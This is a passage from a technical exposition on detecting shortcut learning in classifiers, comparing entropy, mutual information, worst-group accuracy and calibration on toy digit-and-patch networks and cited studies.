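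### Two networks with the same entropy

Consider two invented networks, each tested on ten spurious-only inputs, one per colour. Network F follows the patch. It gives 0.9 to the shortcut class of each patch and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other nine digits. Network K gives 0.9 to class 7 whatever the patch, and divides the rest in the same way. K could be a network that assigns any mostly black image to 7. Every prediction by either network has the entropy

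$$-0.9 \ln 0.9 - 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{9} \approx 0.54 \text{ nats}$$

so the mean entropy, about 24% of the maximum, can't tell them apart. Neither can the mean confidence, which is 0.9 for both. The agreement rate is 100% for F and 10% for K.

One can also separate them without using the pairing from training. Write $p^{(s)}$ for the prediction on patch colour *s*, and $\bar p$ for the average of the ten predictions. Then the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy is

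$$I(S;Y) = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{s} H\big(p^{(s)}\big)$$

This is the mutual information between the patch colour *S* and the class *Y*, which measures how much knowing the colour reduces uncertainty about the class on average. It can't be negative because, as Shannon showed, knowing one variable never increases the average uncertainty about another.

For F, each digit has probability 0.9 on one patch and 0.1/9 on the other nine, so its average probability over the ten patches is 0.1. The average prediction is therefore uniform, with an entropy of 2.30 nats, and the mutual information is 2.30 − 0.54 ≈ 1.76 nats. For K, every prediction is the same as the average prediction, so the entropy of the average is 0.54 nats and the mutual information is 0.

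*Y* here is a class drawn at random according to the output probabilities. If *Y* is instead the top class, the value for K stays at 0, but the value for F rises to 2.30 nats because the colour then determines the class completely.

The identity is standard in information theory, and the 1.76 nats is a calculation from applying it to patches and digits, not a score on a published benchmark. The Inception Score, a measure for programs that generate images, is a well-known use of the same identity. *A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) shows that the score's logarithm is the mutual information between the generated image and the class that a fixed classifier assigns to it. The Inception Score uses the classifier to test the images, whereas the calculation here uses the images to test the classifier.

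Mutual information is also the average KL divergence of the individual predictions from their mean. K's predictions are as far from uniform as F's, at 1.76 nats each, but they all equal their mean, so K's mutual information is zero. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* defines reliance similarly for predictors that output a number, as the mean squared difference between the output and its average over the spurious feature, with the core feature held fixed. This reliance adds directly to the squared error after deployment if the spurious feature no longer carries any information about the target. That result doesn't apply to spurious-only inputs because they have no true class against which to measure error.

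High mutual information shows that the prediction depends on the patch, but not that it matches the digit paired with that patch in training. Suppose a third network always assigns probability 0.9 to the digit after the shortcut class, so that it predicts 4 instead of 3 for a blue patch. The table compares this network with F and K.

| Measure | F | K | Shifted by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy (nats) | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
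| Mean confidence | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agreement rate | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Mean probability of shortcut class | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 1.76 | 0 | 1.76 |

A shift this neat is unlikely, but a network could well respond to a patch's brightness and so assign different colours to different wrong digits. Benny, Galanti and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation*, raise the corresponding objection to the Inception Score, which can be high even if the generated images don't match the classes the user asked for.

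If the mutual information is 0, the patch's colour makes no difference to K's prediction, but the presence of a patch still might. K might predict 7 because the canvas is black or because there is a patch of some colour in the corner. If K also predicts 7 on the neutral input, the patch is probably irrelevant. If K instead spreads its probability across the classes on that input, the presence of a patch affects its prediction.

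### Several images for each patch colour

A real test usually has many images per colour, with the patch in slightly different positions or against different backgrounds. Treating every image as a separate case would count any variation between images as an effect of the patch colour. For example, a network might ignore colour but give class 1 a probability of 0.9 when the patch is a little to the left, and class 7 a probability of 0.9 when it is a little to the right. If half the images of every colour are of each kind, the entropy of the average prediction over all images is 1.12 nats and the average entropy of the individual predictions is 0.54 nats. This leaves 0.57 nats of mutual information between image and class, all of it due to the patch's position rather than its colour.

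Benny and colleagues solve this problem for generated images by averaging the predictions within each condition first. Applied to the patches, their method averages the predictions for all blue patches, then for all orange ones, and so on, and computes the mutual information from these ten averages. In the example they are identical, so the result is 0. The total splits exactly into a part between colours and a part within colours:

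$$I(X;Y) = I(S;Y) + I(X;Y \mid S)$$

where *X* is the individual image. The first part measures the effect of the colour. The second measures how much predictions vary among images with the same colour, and here it accounts for all 0.57 nats.

The averages need enough images to be reliable. Barratt and Sharma criticise the usual practice of computing the Inception Score on chunks of 5,000 images, because with 1,000 classes this leaves about five images per class to estimate the average prediction. They recommend averaging over the whole set. In the patch test, too few images per colour would tend to inflate the part between colours, because chance differences between small groups look like an effect of colour. Shuffling the colour labels and repeating the calculation shows how large a value chance alone produces.

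### Why the mean is not enough

A mean entropy of 1.15 nats could come from a network that is moderately unsure about every patch, or from one that is certain about five colours and gives a uniform prediction for the other five. Only the second has clearly learned some of the pairings. A histogram of the entropies would show the difference. Wimmer and colleagues plot such distributions for digit classifiers tested on a digit absent from training. The networks trained without a shortcut produced widely scattered values, a spread that a mean would have hidden. However, the plots cover only the least confident 20% of predictions, so they omit the confident majority, which matters most when looking for a shortcut.

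Values for each class matter because a shortcut may involve only one class. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment with photographs of dogs, ships and automobiles in which a patch acts as a shortcut for "dog". The test adds the patch to pictures of ships and counts how many the network labels as dogs. If a ten-class network relied on only one of ten patches, with 0.9 on its shortcut class and uniform predictions for the other nine patches, its mean entropy would be 2.13 nats (92% of the maximum) and its mean confidence would be 0.18. The network would seem to ignore the patches if judged by these averages, even though the entropy for the one patch it relied on would be 0.54 nats.

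*Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) reports that adding a spurious patch to KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters, sharply lowered the mean entropy of a group of networks, and that removing the patch raised it again. The characters were present throughout, so the drop shows that the patch made the task easier but does not show how the networks would respond to a patch alone. To find out what the networks relied on, the researchers used heatmaps of the influential pixels, which highlighted the patch for characters of various classes.

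Comparing tasks with different numbers of classes requires normalised entropy. An entropy of 2 nats is 87% of the maximum for ten classes but only 29% for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Predictions on images with no content can still have entropy well below the maximum. Barratt and Sharma fed images of random pixels to an ImageNet classifier and found a mean entropy of 6.51 bits, about 65% of the possible 9.97. Entropy on the neutral inputs is therefore a better reference point than ln *C*.

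Normalising entropy sets its maximum at 1 for every task, but the same confidence still gives different values depending on the number of classes. A network that gives 0.9 to one class and spreads the rest evenly has a normalised entropy of 0.47 with two classes, 0.24 with ten and 0.15 with 1,000. The baseline for agreement also changes, from 50% to 10% to 0.1% if every class has its own equally common spurious feature. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the spurious feature. With two equally common backgrounds, such as land and water, it is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many kinds of bird the network can tell apart.

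## Why two networks with equal accuracy can rely on the shortcut to different degrees

Accuracy is simpler than entropy or mutual information and doesn't require images without digits, but it measures only how often the correct class has the highest logit. A patch can raise the logit of its shortcut class substantially without changing which class has the highest logit, so accuracy stays the same.

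### Three networks with perfect accuracy

In three hypothetical classifiers for the ten digits, the shape of a digit adds 6 to the logit of its class, the patch adds *b* to the logit of its shortcut class, and everything else contributes 0. The networks differ only in *b*, which is 0, 2 or 5.

On a correlated input, such as a 3 with a blue patch, class 3 has a logit of 6 + *b* and the other nine classes have 0. On a conflicting input, such as a 3 with an orange patch, class 3 has 6, class 7 has *b*, and the other eight have 0. Because *b* is less than 6 in all three networks, each predicts 3 for both inputs and is 100% accurate on both test sets.

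Removing the digit removes its 6. This leaves one logit of *b* and nine of 0, so the confidence is

$$p = \frac{e^b}{e^b + 9}$$

and the entropy, after substituting the softmax into Shannon's formula, is

$$H = \ln(e^b + 9) - b\,p$$

For *b* = 2, $e^b$ is 7.39, so the confidence is 7.39/16.39 ≈ 0.45 and the entropy is 2.7966 − 0.9017 ≈ 1.89 nats. The same arithmetic gives the other columns.

| | *b* = 0 | *b* = 2 | *b* = 5 |
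|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, correlated | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy, conflicting | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Confidence, conflicting | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Confidence, spurious-only | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| Entropy, spurious-only (nats) | 2.30 | 1.89 | 0.34 |

The third row shows some evidence of the difference on conflicting inputs. Confidence drops to 0.72 for *b* = 5, which anyone looking at the probabilities would notice. The network with *b* = 2 would be much harder to pick out, at 0.96 against 0.98.

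Accuracy has a threshold, and reliance below it costs nothing. The squared error of a predictor that outputs a number has no such threshold.

### The assumption that contributions add up

The example assumes that the patch adds the same *b* whether or not a digit is present. This is exactly true of a linear model like the one Puli and colleagues studied, but it may not be true of a deep network, because the activations in its last hidden layer may depend on the combination of digit and patch.

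Suppose the patch adds 5 to its shortcut class only when the image contains a digit. On a blank canvas all ten logits are then 0 and the entropy is 2.30 nats, as if the network ignored patches, so the spurious-only test would miss the shortcut. On conflicting inputs, however, the network behaves exactly like the one with *b* = 5. The network that Wolff and Wolff trained on moderately varied digits, which did well with both features and poorly with either alone, may have worked this way.

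Deleting the digit can also make a network appear to rely on a shortcut when it doesn't, because the deletion may introduce a new cue, such as darkness that makes the network predict 1. Neutral inputs help with this problem but not with missed shortcuts.

### When the core feature weakens

The networks' different reliance on the patch affects their predictions when the digit is blurred, faint or partly covered. If the digit's contribution falls from 6 to 4, the networks with *b* = 0 and *b* = 2 still classify a 3 with an orange patch as a 3, with probabilities of 0.86 and 0.78. The network with *b* = 5 predicts 7 with a probability of 0.70. Its accuracy on conflicting inputs falls from 100% to 0%, while all three networks still classify every correlated input correctly.

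Real digits vary, so the change would be less abrupt. If the digit's contribution were normally distributed across images with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, the network with *b* = 5 would get about 16% of conflicting inputs wrong before any blurring, and the network with *b* = 2 about 0.003%. If blurring lowered the mean to 4, the error rates would be about 84% and 2.3%.

Accuracy on conflicting inputs therefore depends on how far the digit's contribution exceeds the patch's, whereas the spurious-only test depends only on *b*. If the digit adds 12 and the patch adds 5, a network also has an entropy of 0.34 nats on a lone patch, but it could lose half of the digit's contribution and still classify every conflicting input correctly. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) derives a similar result for data with normally distributed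 features, where the error on the group with the highest error depends on separate terms for the spurious and core features.

The core feature can be weak in real photographs. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, include a photograph of a matchstick that is mostly outside the frame. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 still classified it correctly, apparently from the flame. The same network classified a fireboat as an airship, apparently because of a cloudy sky.

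To see whether spurious features more often caused errors or prevented them, the researchers compared the images that the network wrongly assigned to a class with those it assigned correctly. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images had stronger spurious features and weaker core features, while the reverse was true in 17. Spurious features thus seem to have caused errors more often, though the matchstick is a fair example of one that helped.

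### Scoring an image that contains no digit

"Accuracy on spurious-only inputs" is ambiguous because an image without a digit has no true class, so accuracy can only be calculated after choosing a label. If that label is the shortcut class, the accuracy is the agreement rate, which is how often the network predicts the shortcut class, and a score of 100% is a bad sign.

The ambiguity is easier to overlook with photographs, because an image keeps its original label after the object is removed. Xiao and colleagues report that a network classified 40.5% of tiled backgrounds "correctly", that is, with the original label. A higher percentage means that the network gets more information from the background.

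Even as an agreement rate, the score separates the three networks poorly. It is 100% for both *b* = 2 and *b* = 5, although the confidences are 0.45 and 0.94. With *b* = 0 all ten classes tie, and a single predicted class can't show that. Software that breaks ties by returning the first class would always predict 0, which matches one colour in ten.

It also matters which network produced the score, as with the networks trained on backgrounds or hypotheses alone. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), which audits a fake news corpus, treats the success of its metadata-only probes as a reason to scrutinise the benchmark rather than the model.

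### Core accuracy among ImageNet models

Singla and Feizi's noise test let researchers look for hidden differences between real networks. In 2022, Singla and colleagues extended the masks from 232 classes to all 1,000 and tested 42 pretrained models. Core accuracy is a model's accuracy when noise is added everywhere except on the object, while spurious accuracy is its accuracy when noise is added only to the object.

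The original version calculated the two from different sets of images, so they weren't comparable. The new version used the same images for both, widened each core mask to cover more of the object, and counted everything outside it as non-core. The standard deviation of the noise stayed at 0.25. The table shows four of the 42 models, with accuracies in percent.

| Model | Unedited images | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | Relative core sensitivity |
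|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 87.18 | 91.16 | 82.32 | 0.33 |
| Inception-V4 | 87.55 | 81.93 | 67.70 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50 | 92.22 | 84.47 | 57.59 | 0.46 |
| Swin-T | 92.19 | 91.45 | 86.33 | 0.23 |

Singla and colleagues use the top two models, both convolutional networks, to argue that standard accuracy is not enough to judge a model. The two differ by only 0.37 points in accuracy on unedited images but by 9.23 points in core accuracy. However, EfficientNet-B4 also does much better with noise on the object itself. It seems to tolerate noise better anywhere in the image, so the 9-point gap probably overstates any difference in what the two networks rely on.

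The last column is an attempt to correct for this. Relative core sensitivity divides the gap between core accuracy $a_C$ and spurious accuracy $a_S$ by the largest gap possible for a model with the same average of the two, $\bar a$:

$$\mathrm{RCS} = \frac{a_C - a_S}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}$$

For ResNet-50, the gap is 26.9 points out of a possible 57.9, a ratio of 0.46. Swin-T, a vision transformer with practically the same accuracy on unedited images, has a ratio of 0.23. These ratios suggest that the two models rely on the shortcut to different degrees, but ranking them by core accuracy reverses their order.

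Swin-T loses only 6 points when noise covers the object. It may be relying on the background, or it may still recognise the object, and which ranking to believe depends on the reason. A network that didn't use backgrounds at all but could still recognise objects through noise of this strength would have equal core and spurious accuracy, and so a relative core sensitivity of 0. The correction therefore doesn't fully remove the effect of noise tolerance.

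For the same reason, one should be careful with the study's finding that transformers rely more on spurious features than convolutional networks do (transformers averaged 0.23 and convolutional networks 0.41). The transformer most harmed by the noise, the very small ViT-T/16, scored 0.52, higher than most of the convolutional networks.

Adversarial training lowered the average relative core sensitivity of the ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. Two of the four adversarially trained networks were trained against small changes to the input and scored slightly higher than their ordinary counterparts. One was higher by 0.007, with both scores rounding to 0.42, and the other scored 0.48 against 0.46. The entire drop came from the two trained against larger changes, which both scored 0.31. Those two were also 5 and 10 points less accurate on unedited images, so they aren't examples of networks with equal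 accuracy.

The study's own training method, Core Risk Minimization, gives a cleaner comparison because the architecture and the data stay fixed. It minimises the usual cross-entropy loss ℓ on images with noise outside the core mask *c*:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x + z \odot (1-c)),\, y\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights θ, and *z* is the noise. If the mask covers the whole image, this is ordinary training. The researchers left the noise out of randomly chosen batches because networks that always trained with it became less accurate on ordinary images. They also tried saliency regularisation, which penalises the network according to how strongly the loss responds to pixels outside the mask.

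ResNet-50s with ordinary training averaged 74.4% accuracy on unedited images over four runs, and those trained with both techniques averaged 75.0%, also over four runs. Using both techniques raised core accuracy from 52.0% to 63.9% and lowered spurious accuracy from 12.1% to 9.0%. Comparing only accuracy on unedited images would therefore suggest that the training method made little difference.

Some of the gain in core accuracy may come simply from training on the same kind of noisy background that the test uses. The penalty alone, which adds no noise, raised core accuracy by only 2.4 points.

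### Similar evidence without added noise

Networks can rely on the shortcut to different degrees even if they share an architecture and a training procedure. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) compared 15 Inception networks that started from different random weights. They reached similar accuracy on ImageNet but varied in how strongly they preferred to match objects by shape.

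Wimmer and colleagues come closer to the three invented networks because they varied the share of training images that contained a colour shortcut. Compared with training without colour, colouring half of the images barely changed accuracy on uncoloured digits, which was 95%, but it already had some effect on the uncertainty estimates. Colouring all of them reduced accuracy to 41%. The estimates came from small ensembles and covered only the least confident predictions on images that contained digits, so the result supports the general point but does not test lone patches.

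In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) compared two networks that detect eyeglasses, a ResNet-50 with 99.70% accuracy and a vision transformer, SWAG, with 99.17%. They made faces with StyleGAN, an image generator whose internal channels control visible attributes such as eyebrows or lighting. They changed one channel at a time and counted it as influential if the network's logit fell by more than 40%. A vision-language model then judged whether the change had affected the glasses.

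Glasses accounted for 65% of the influential channels for the ResNet-50 and 41% for SWAG. The difference was larger when counted by images instead of channels, at 79% and 33%. The accuracies are less close than they look, since SWAG makes almost three times as many errors, but you can't tell from either error rate how often irrelevant changes move the logit. The result depends on the generator changing one attribute at a time, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge it does imperfectly.

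Reliance also varied at similar accuracy in a very different task. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, asked language models which of two simulated patients to prioritise. They measured reliance as the change in the probability of choosing a patient when fields linked to a hidden group changed and the clinical fields did not. Two sets of labelled examples in the prompt led to similar error rates, 27.3% and 25.8%, but to reliance of +10.1 and −8.1 percentage points. In another condition, reliance differed by 16.7 points across models while accuracy differed by about 2.

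Across all conditions, the correlation between reliance and excess error was 0.26 after adjusting for the number of fields, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.56. This is consistent with a moderate relationship, but not one strong enough to infer reliance from accuracy.

### When accuracy is enough

Many of these examples depend on an uninformative measure of accuracy, the average over a test set in which the shortcut is correlated with the label. Researchers who study spurious correlations rarely report only this average. They usually divide the test data into groups and also report the lowest group accuracy.

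*Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) defines a group as a combination of a class and a value of the spurious feature. Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, has four groups, including waterbirds on land. The dataset of digits with patches has a hundred groups, only ten of which occur in training. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy of any group.

Worst-group accuracy often reveals a shortcut without entropy. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026), ordinary training on Waterbirds gives a worst-group accuracy of 57.3%. The paper's method raises it to 80.8%, and training with the true group labels raises it to 85.8%. Average accuracy can easily hide such a problem. If 95% of a test set were correlated images and a network classified all of them correctly, its overall accuracy would be 97.9% even if it scored only 57.3% on the rest.

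However, the images must be new to the network. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that networks often reached perfect accuracy on minority groups in the training set because they had memorised those examples. Accuracy on the same groups fell steeply on test data, especially where the spurious feature was simple.

Comparing accuracy with and without the spurious feature can work equally well. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained classifiers to recognise sounds such as running liquid. Every liquid clip in one classifier's training data also contained a woman speaking, while none did in the other's. On test clips with speech, the two classifiers had nearly equal recall (the average of the shares of liquid and other clips classified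 correctly), at 0.847 and 0.829. On clips without speech, recall fell to 0.579 for the classifier trained with speech and stayed at 0.829 for the other.

The researchers found significant drops of this kind for four of five pairs of sounds. The exception was dogs with clocks, where recall rose from 0.791 to 0.797. But the two test sets contain different recordings of the target sound, so one set may be harder than the other. For birds with wind, recall fell from 0.889 to 0.713 when the wind was absent, but it also fell from 0.845 to 0.762 for the classifier trained without wind. Harder recordings could therefore account for almost half of the drop. The liquid result doesn't have this problem, because the classifier trained without speech did equally well on both sets.

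Accuracy also works for comparing many models at once. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) measures how much 326 image models focus on the object, using a background swap like that of Xiao and colleagues.

Accuracy also has the advantage of counting actual errors. A confidence of 0.94 on a lone patch is measured on an image that no user is likely to submit, whereas a worst-group accuracy of 57.3% means that the network gets more than two in five members of a real group wrong. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measure shortcut learning as the increase in error on clean test images from a network trained on clean data to one trained on data with a shortcut.

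That increase can come from encoding the spurious feature or from losing core features, and retraining parts of one network on the other's data separates the two causes. Early layers mostly contributed by encoding the spurious feature, and later layers mostly by losing core features. In the three-network example, the first cause would be a larger *b*, and the second would be a digit that contributes less than 6. Spurious-only entropy responds only to the larger *b*, so it would miss the damage from lost core features, which an error rate includes.

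Li and colleagues call one feature a shortcut relative to another only if the network relies on it more, as shown by its performance on conflicting samples. The digit outweighs the patch in all three networks, including the one with *b* = 5, so the patch would not count as a shortcut in any of them. This definition is reasonable if the only concern is which feature determines the prediction on clear images.

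Accuracy on conflicting inputs is enough to predict errors in use if the core features in the test images are as faint as those in the images the network will classify. It is also enough to show that a shortcut exists if the accuracy gap between groups is large and each group has enough images. But it does little to distinguish networks that all score near 100%, or to predict accuracy on blurred digits if every test digit is sharp.

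Blurring the digits in a conflicting test set step by step extends the accuracy test to show this difference. The network with *b* = 5 starts to fail once the digit contributes less than 5, and the network with *b* = 2 only once it contributes less than 2. If blurring weakens the digit equally in both networks, the one that fails first relies more on the patch relative to the digit.

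## Other causes of low or high entropy, and how to control for them

### The scale of the logits

In the three-network example, the network with *b* = 5 has a confidence of 0.94 on a lone patch. Dividing all its logits by 2 lowers that confidence to 0.58 but changes no predictions, because the logits stay in the same order. The table shows the effect on other kinds of input.

| | Original logits | Logits divided by 2 |
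|---|---|---|
| Confidence, correlated | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Confidence, conflicting | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Confidence, spurious-only | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Entropy, spurious-only (nats) | 0.34 | 1.62 |
| Patch contribution divided by digit contribution | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Scaling the logits can also make a network seem more reliant on the shortcut than it is. In the network with *b* = 2, multiplying the logits by 2.5 raises confidence on the patch alone from 0.45 to 0.94, although the digit still has three times the weight of the patch.

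Trained networks differ in the scale of their logits for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the cross-entropy loss further by becoming more confident. In their experiments, networks tended to be more overconfident if they were deeper, wider, or trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. If two training methods use different amounts of weight decay, the resulting networks may differ in entropy on lone patches for that reason alone.

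A network is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, for example, 80 should be correct. To measure this, Guo and colleagues sorted predictions into 15 bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. A 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, had an average gap of 16.5 percentage points. LeNet, a much smaller and older network, had a gap of 4.9 points.

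Temperature scaling corrects such gaps with a single number. After training, one keeps the network's weights fixed and chooses the temperature *T* that minimises the cross-entropy loss on validation data, using the probabilities

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the network less confident. Temperature scaling reduced the gap to 1.3 points for the 110-layer ResNet and also worked well on most of the other datasets.

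Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, give a short proof that a higher temperature never lowers the entropy of a classifier's prediction. With β = 1/*T*,

$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(z)$$

where the variance is that of the logit of a class drawn according to the output probabilities. On a lone patch at *T* = 1, this variance is 1.35 for *b* = 5 and 0.99 for *b* = 2, so a small change in temperature moves the first entropy more than the second.

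Using the same temperature for two networks therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Of the two networks compared earlier, the first splits its probability equally between 3 and 8, and the second gives 0.8 to the shortcut class. Halving the temperature leaves the first network's entropy at 0.69 nats but lowers the second's from 0.94 to 0.06, so the second now has the lower entropy. Temperature also affects mutual information. Doubling the temperature of network F, which gives 0.9 to the shortcut class of every patch, lowers its mutual information from 1.76 to 0.51 nats, while the agreement rate stays at 100%.

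Temperature scaling also fails when a network makes no errors on the validation data. Mattei and Loureiro show that the loss then keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero. All three invented networks classify every validation image correctly, so the procedure would push the confidence on a lone patch towards 1 for both *b* = 2 and *b* = 5 and erase the difference between them. Mattei and Loureiro suggest not letting the temperature fall below 1, or regularising the fit slightly. A lower limit of 1 would leave these networks unchanged, so it would preserve the difference in confidence but wouldn't correct for scale.

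It therefore makes sense to report at least one measure that doesn't depend on temperature. The agreement rate is one, but it can't distinguish *b* = 2 from *b* = 5. Dividing the patch's contribution to the logits by the digit's does distinguish them, giving 0.33 for *b* = 2 and 0.83 for *b* = 5. In a real network, one could estimate the two contributions from spurious-only and core-only inputs, but this ratio comes from the toy example and is not an established measure.

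### Why calibration on ordinary data is not enough

Guo and colleagues assume that training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) also describes temperature scaling as a method for a single domain. A lone patch on a blank canvas comes from a different distribution. It also has no true class, so the classifier's confidence cannot be compared with its accuracy on such patches.

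The fitted temperature also depends on how strongly the spurious feature correlates with the class in the validation data. Suppose a network uses only the patch and always gives 0.95 to the shortcut class. If 95% of validation images follow the pairing from training, and the exceptions are spread evenly over the other digits, the network is perfectly calibrated and the best temperature is 1. If the colours in the validation data are random, the patch carries no information, and the loss is lowest when every prediction is uniform. The fitted temperature then grows without limit, and the entropy on a lone patch rises to 2.30 nats. The network would appear to ignore patches, even though its weights have not changed. Validation data used to compare shortcut reliance should therefore have the same correlation as the training data.

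A low calibration error on such data doesn't rule out a shortcut, as the patch-only network shows. Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *The Reliability Paradox*, found something similar in five language models, each fine-tuned on eight text classification tasks. They counted a prediction as based on a shortcut if the words that influenced it most were also among the 5% of words most strongly associated with the predicted label. By this criterion, BERT used shortcuts for 97% of its predictions on AG News, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, and for 95% on a hate speech dataset. Its calibration error was 0.01 on the first and 0.36 on the second. According to Bihani and Rayz, the errors differ because the shortcuts in the news articles usually led to the right label.

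They also conclude that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but their results support this less well. On TREC, a dataset of questions, BERT had both the highest share of shortcut predictions and by far the worst calibration. Their criterion for shortcuts is also broad, since it would count "awesome" as a shortcut for a positive review. The safer conclusion is that calibration error and shortcut reliance measure different things.

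### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A network can be confident on an image without a digit even if it ignores the patch. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) give a mathematical reason in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and many networks apply it between layers. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

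Now multiply an input *x* by a larger and larger number α. Because the number of regions is finite and each is convex, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the logit of class *k* is

$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. If one class has the largest $v_k \cdot x$, its lead over the others grows in proportion to α, and its probability approaches 1. Hein and colleagues prove that this happens in almost every direction, provided that no region has the same $v_k$ for two classes. Temperature scaling can't prevent it, because dividing by a fixed *T* only means that α has to be larger.

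The theorem doesn't apply directly to images because pixel values have an upper limit, but in practice this limit does little to prevent overconfidence. Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until a network trained on MNIST was 99.9% confident, and the median factor was only 1.5. After they brought the pixels back into the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 98.7% of the images. Standardising each image separately can similarly raise confidence because it amplifies a lone patch.

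The networks' predictions on noise were far from uniform, even without any search for inputs that produce high confidence. The table shows the mean confidence of ordinarily trained networks on their own test images and on smoothed noise. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-10 of small photographs of animals and vehicles. All three datasets have ten classes, so a uniform prediction would have a confidence of 0.10.

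| Trained on | Own test images | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| SVHN | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

The invented network with *b* = 2 has a confidence of 0.45 on a lone patch. In a real digit classifier, a similar value would be weak evidence of a shortcut because noise alone can produce it.

Neutral inputs reveal this kind of confidence, but subtracting their entropy from that of the spurious-only inputs can give the wrong answer. Suppose the darkness of a blank canvas adds 5 to the logit of class 1, and a blue patch adds 2 to the logit of class 3. On the neutral input, the network predicts class 1 with a confidence of 0.94 and an entropy of 0.34 nats. With the patch, it still predicts class 1, but the confidence falls to 0.91 and the entropy rises to 0.48 nats. The agreement rate for this colour is therefore zero, even though the patch adds the same 2 to the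 logit of class 3 as it does in the network with *b* = 2.

Comparing logits recovers the effect. The logit of class 3 minus that of any other class is 2 higher with the patch than without it. If only the probabilities are available, the logarithm of the ratio between two of them equals the difference between their logits, because the softmax turns differences between logits into ratios of probabilities. Averaging the change in this difference over the ten colours gives an estimate of *b* that excludes the effect of the canvas. The estimate still depends on temperature, so it would need to be divided by the digit's contribution.

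Noise images cannot replace matched neutral inputs. Hein and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network in the ordinary way and a second to give uniform predictions on noise. Mean confidence on noise was 0.83 for the ordinary network and 0.10 for the second. On CIFAR-100 photographs, which show other kinds of object, both networks had a mean confidence of 0.76. If noise images had been used as the neutral inputs, the second network would have seemed completely uncertain about unfamiliar images.

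### When high entropy is falsely reassuring

High entropy on a lone patch may mean that the network ignores the patch, or that it relies on the patch only when a digit is also present. Radial basis function networks are an extreme example of the second case. Their logits depend on the distance between the input and the training examples, and Hein and colleagues prove that these networks' predictions become nearly uniform far from the training data. If an image without a digit is far enough from every training image, such a network will have close to maximum entropy on it, even if the patch determines every prediction on ordinary images.

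Other networks could show a weaker version of the same problem. Suppose the patch contributes 5 in training images but only 1 when an unfamiliar filler replaces the digit and disrupts the network. The confidence is then 0.23 and the entropy 2.23 nats, close to the maximum of 2.30. The neutral input's entropy is also close to the maximum, so the two results are nearly the same as for a network that makes very little use of the patch.

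One way to detect this is to test a network known to rely on the patch, as a positive control. It could have the same architecture but learn from images in which the label follows the patch and the digit is random. If this network is also uncertain about the edited images, the edit is probably the cause of the uncertainty, and the test needs a different edit. If it is confident, the edit leaves the patch usable, though the suspect network may still respond to the edit differently. For photographs, the networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on backgrounds alone could serve as this control.

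A positive control doesn't help if the patch affects the output only in combination with a digit, as in the previous section's example. Such a shortcut can be detected by keeping the digit and changing the patch. If the digit contributes 6 and the patch 5, the logit of class 3 exceeds that of class 7 by 11 on a 3 with a blue patch. Changing the patch to orange, the colour paired with 7, reduces the difference to 1. The change of 10 is twice *b*, because the patch stops supporting one class and starts supporting the other. A network that ignores patches would show no change.

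Fading the digit in small steps shows where the effect disappears. If the contributions add up, changing the patch always shifts the difference by 10, however faint the digit is. If the patch works only when a digit is present, the shift shrinks at some point as the digit fades. Replacing the digit with another shape might also keep the patch working, but the shape could itself suggest a class. Letters would be a poor choice, because the MNIST network that Hein and colleagues tested had a mean confidence of 0.82 on handwritten letters.

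These arguments show that high entropy can hide a shortcut, but they don't show how often it does.

### A background that raised entropy

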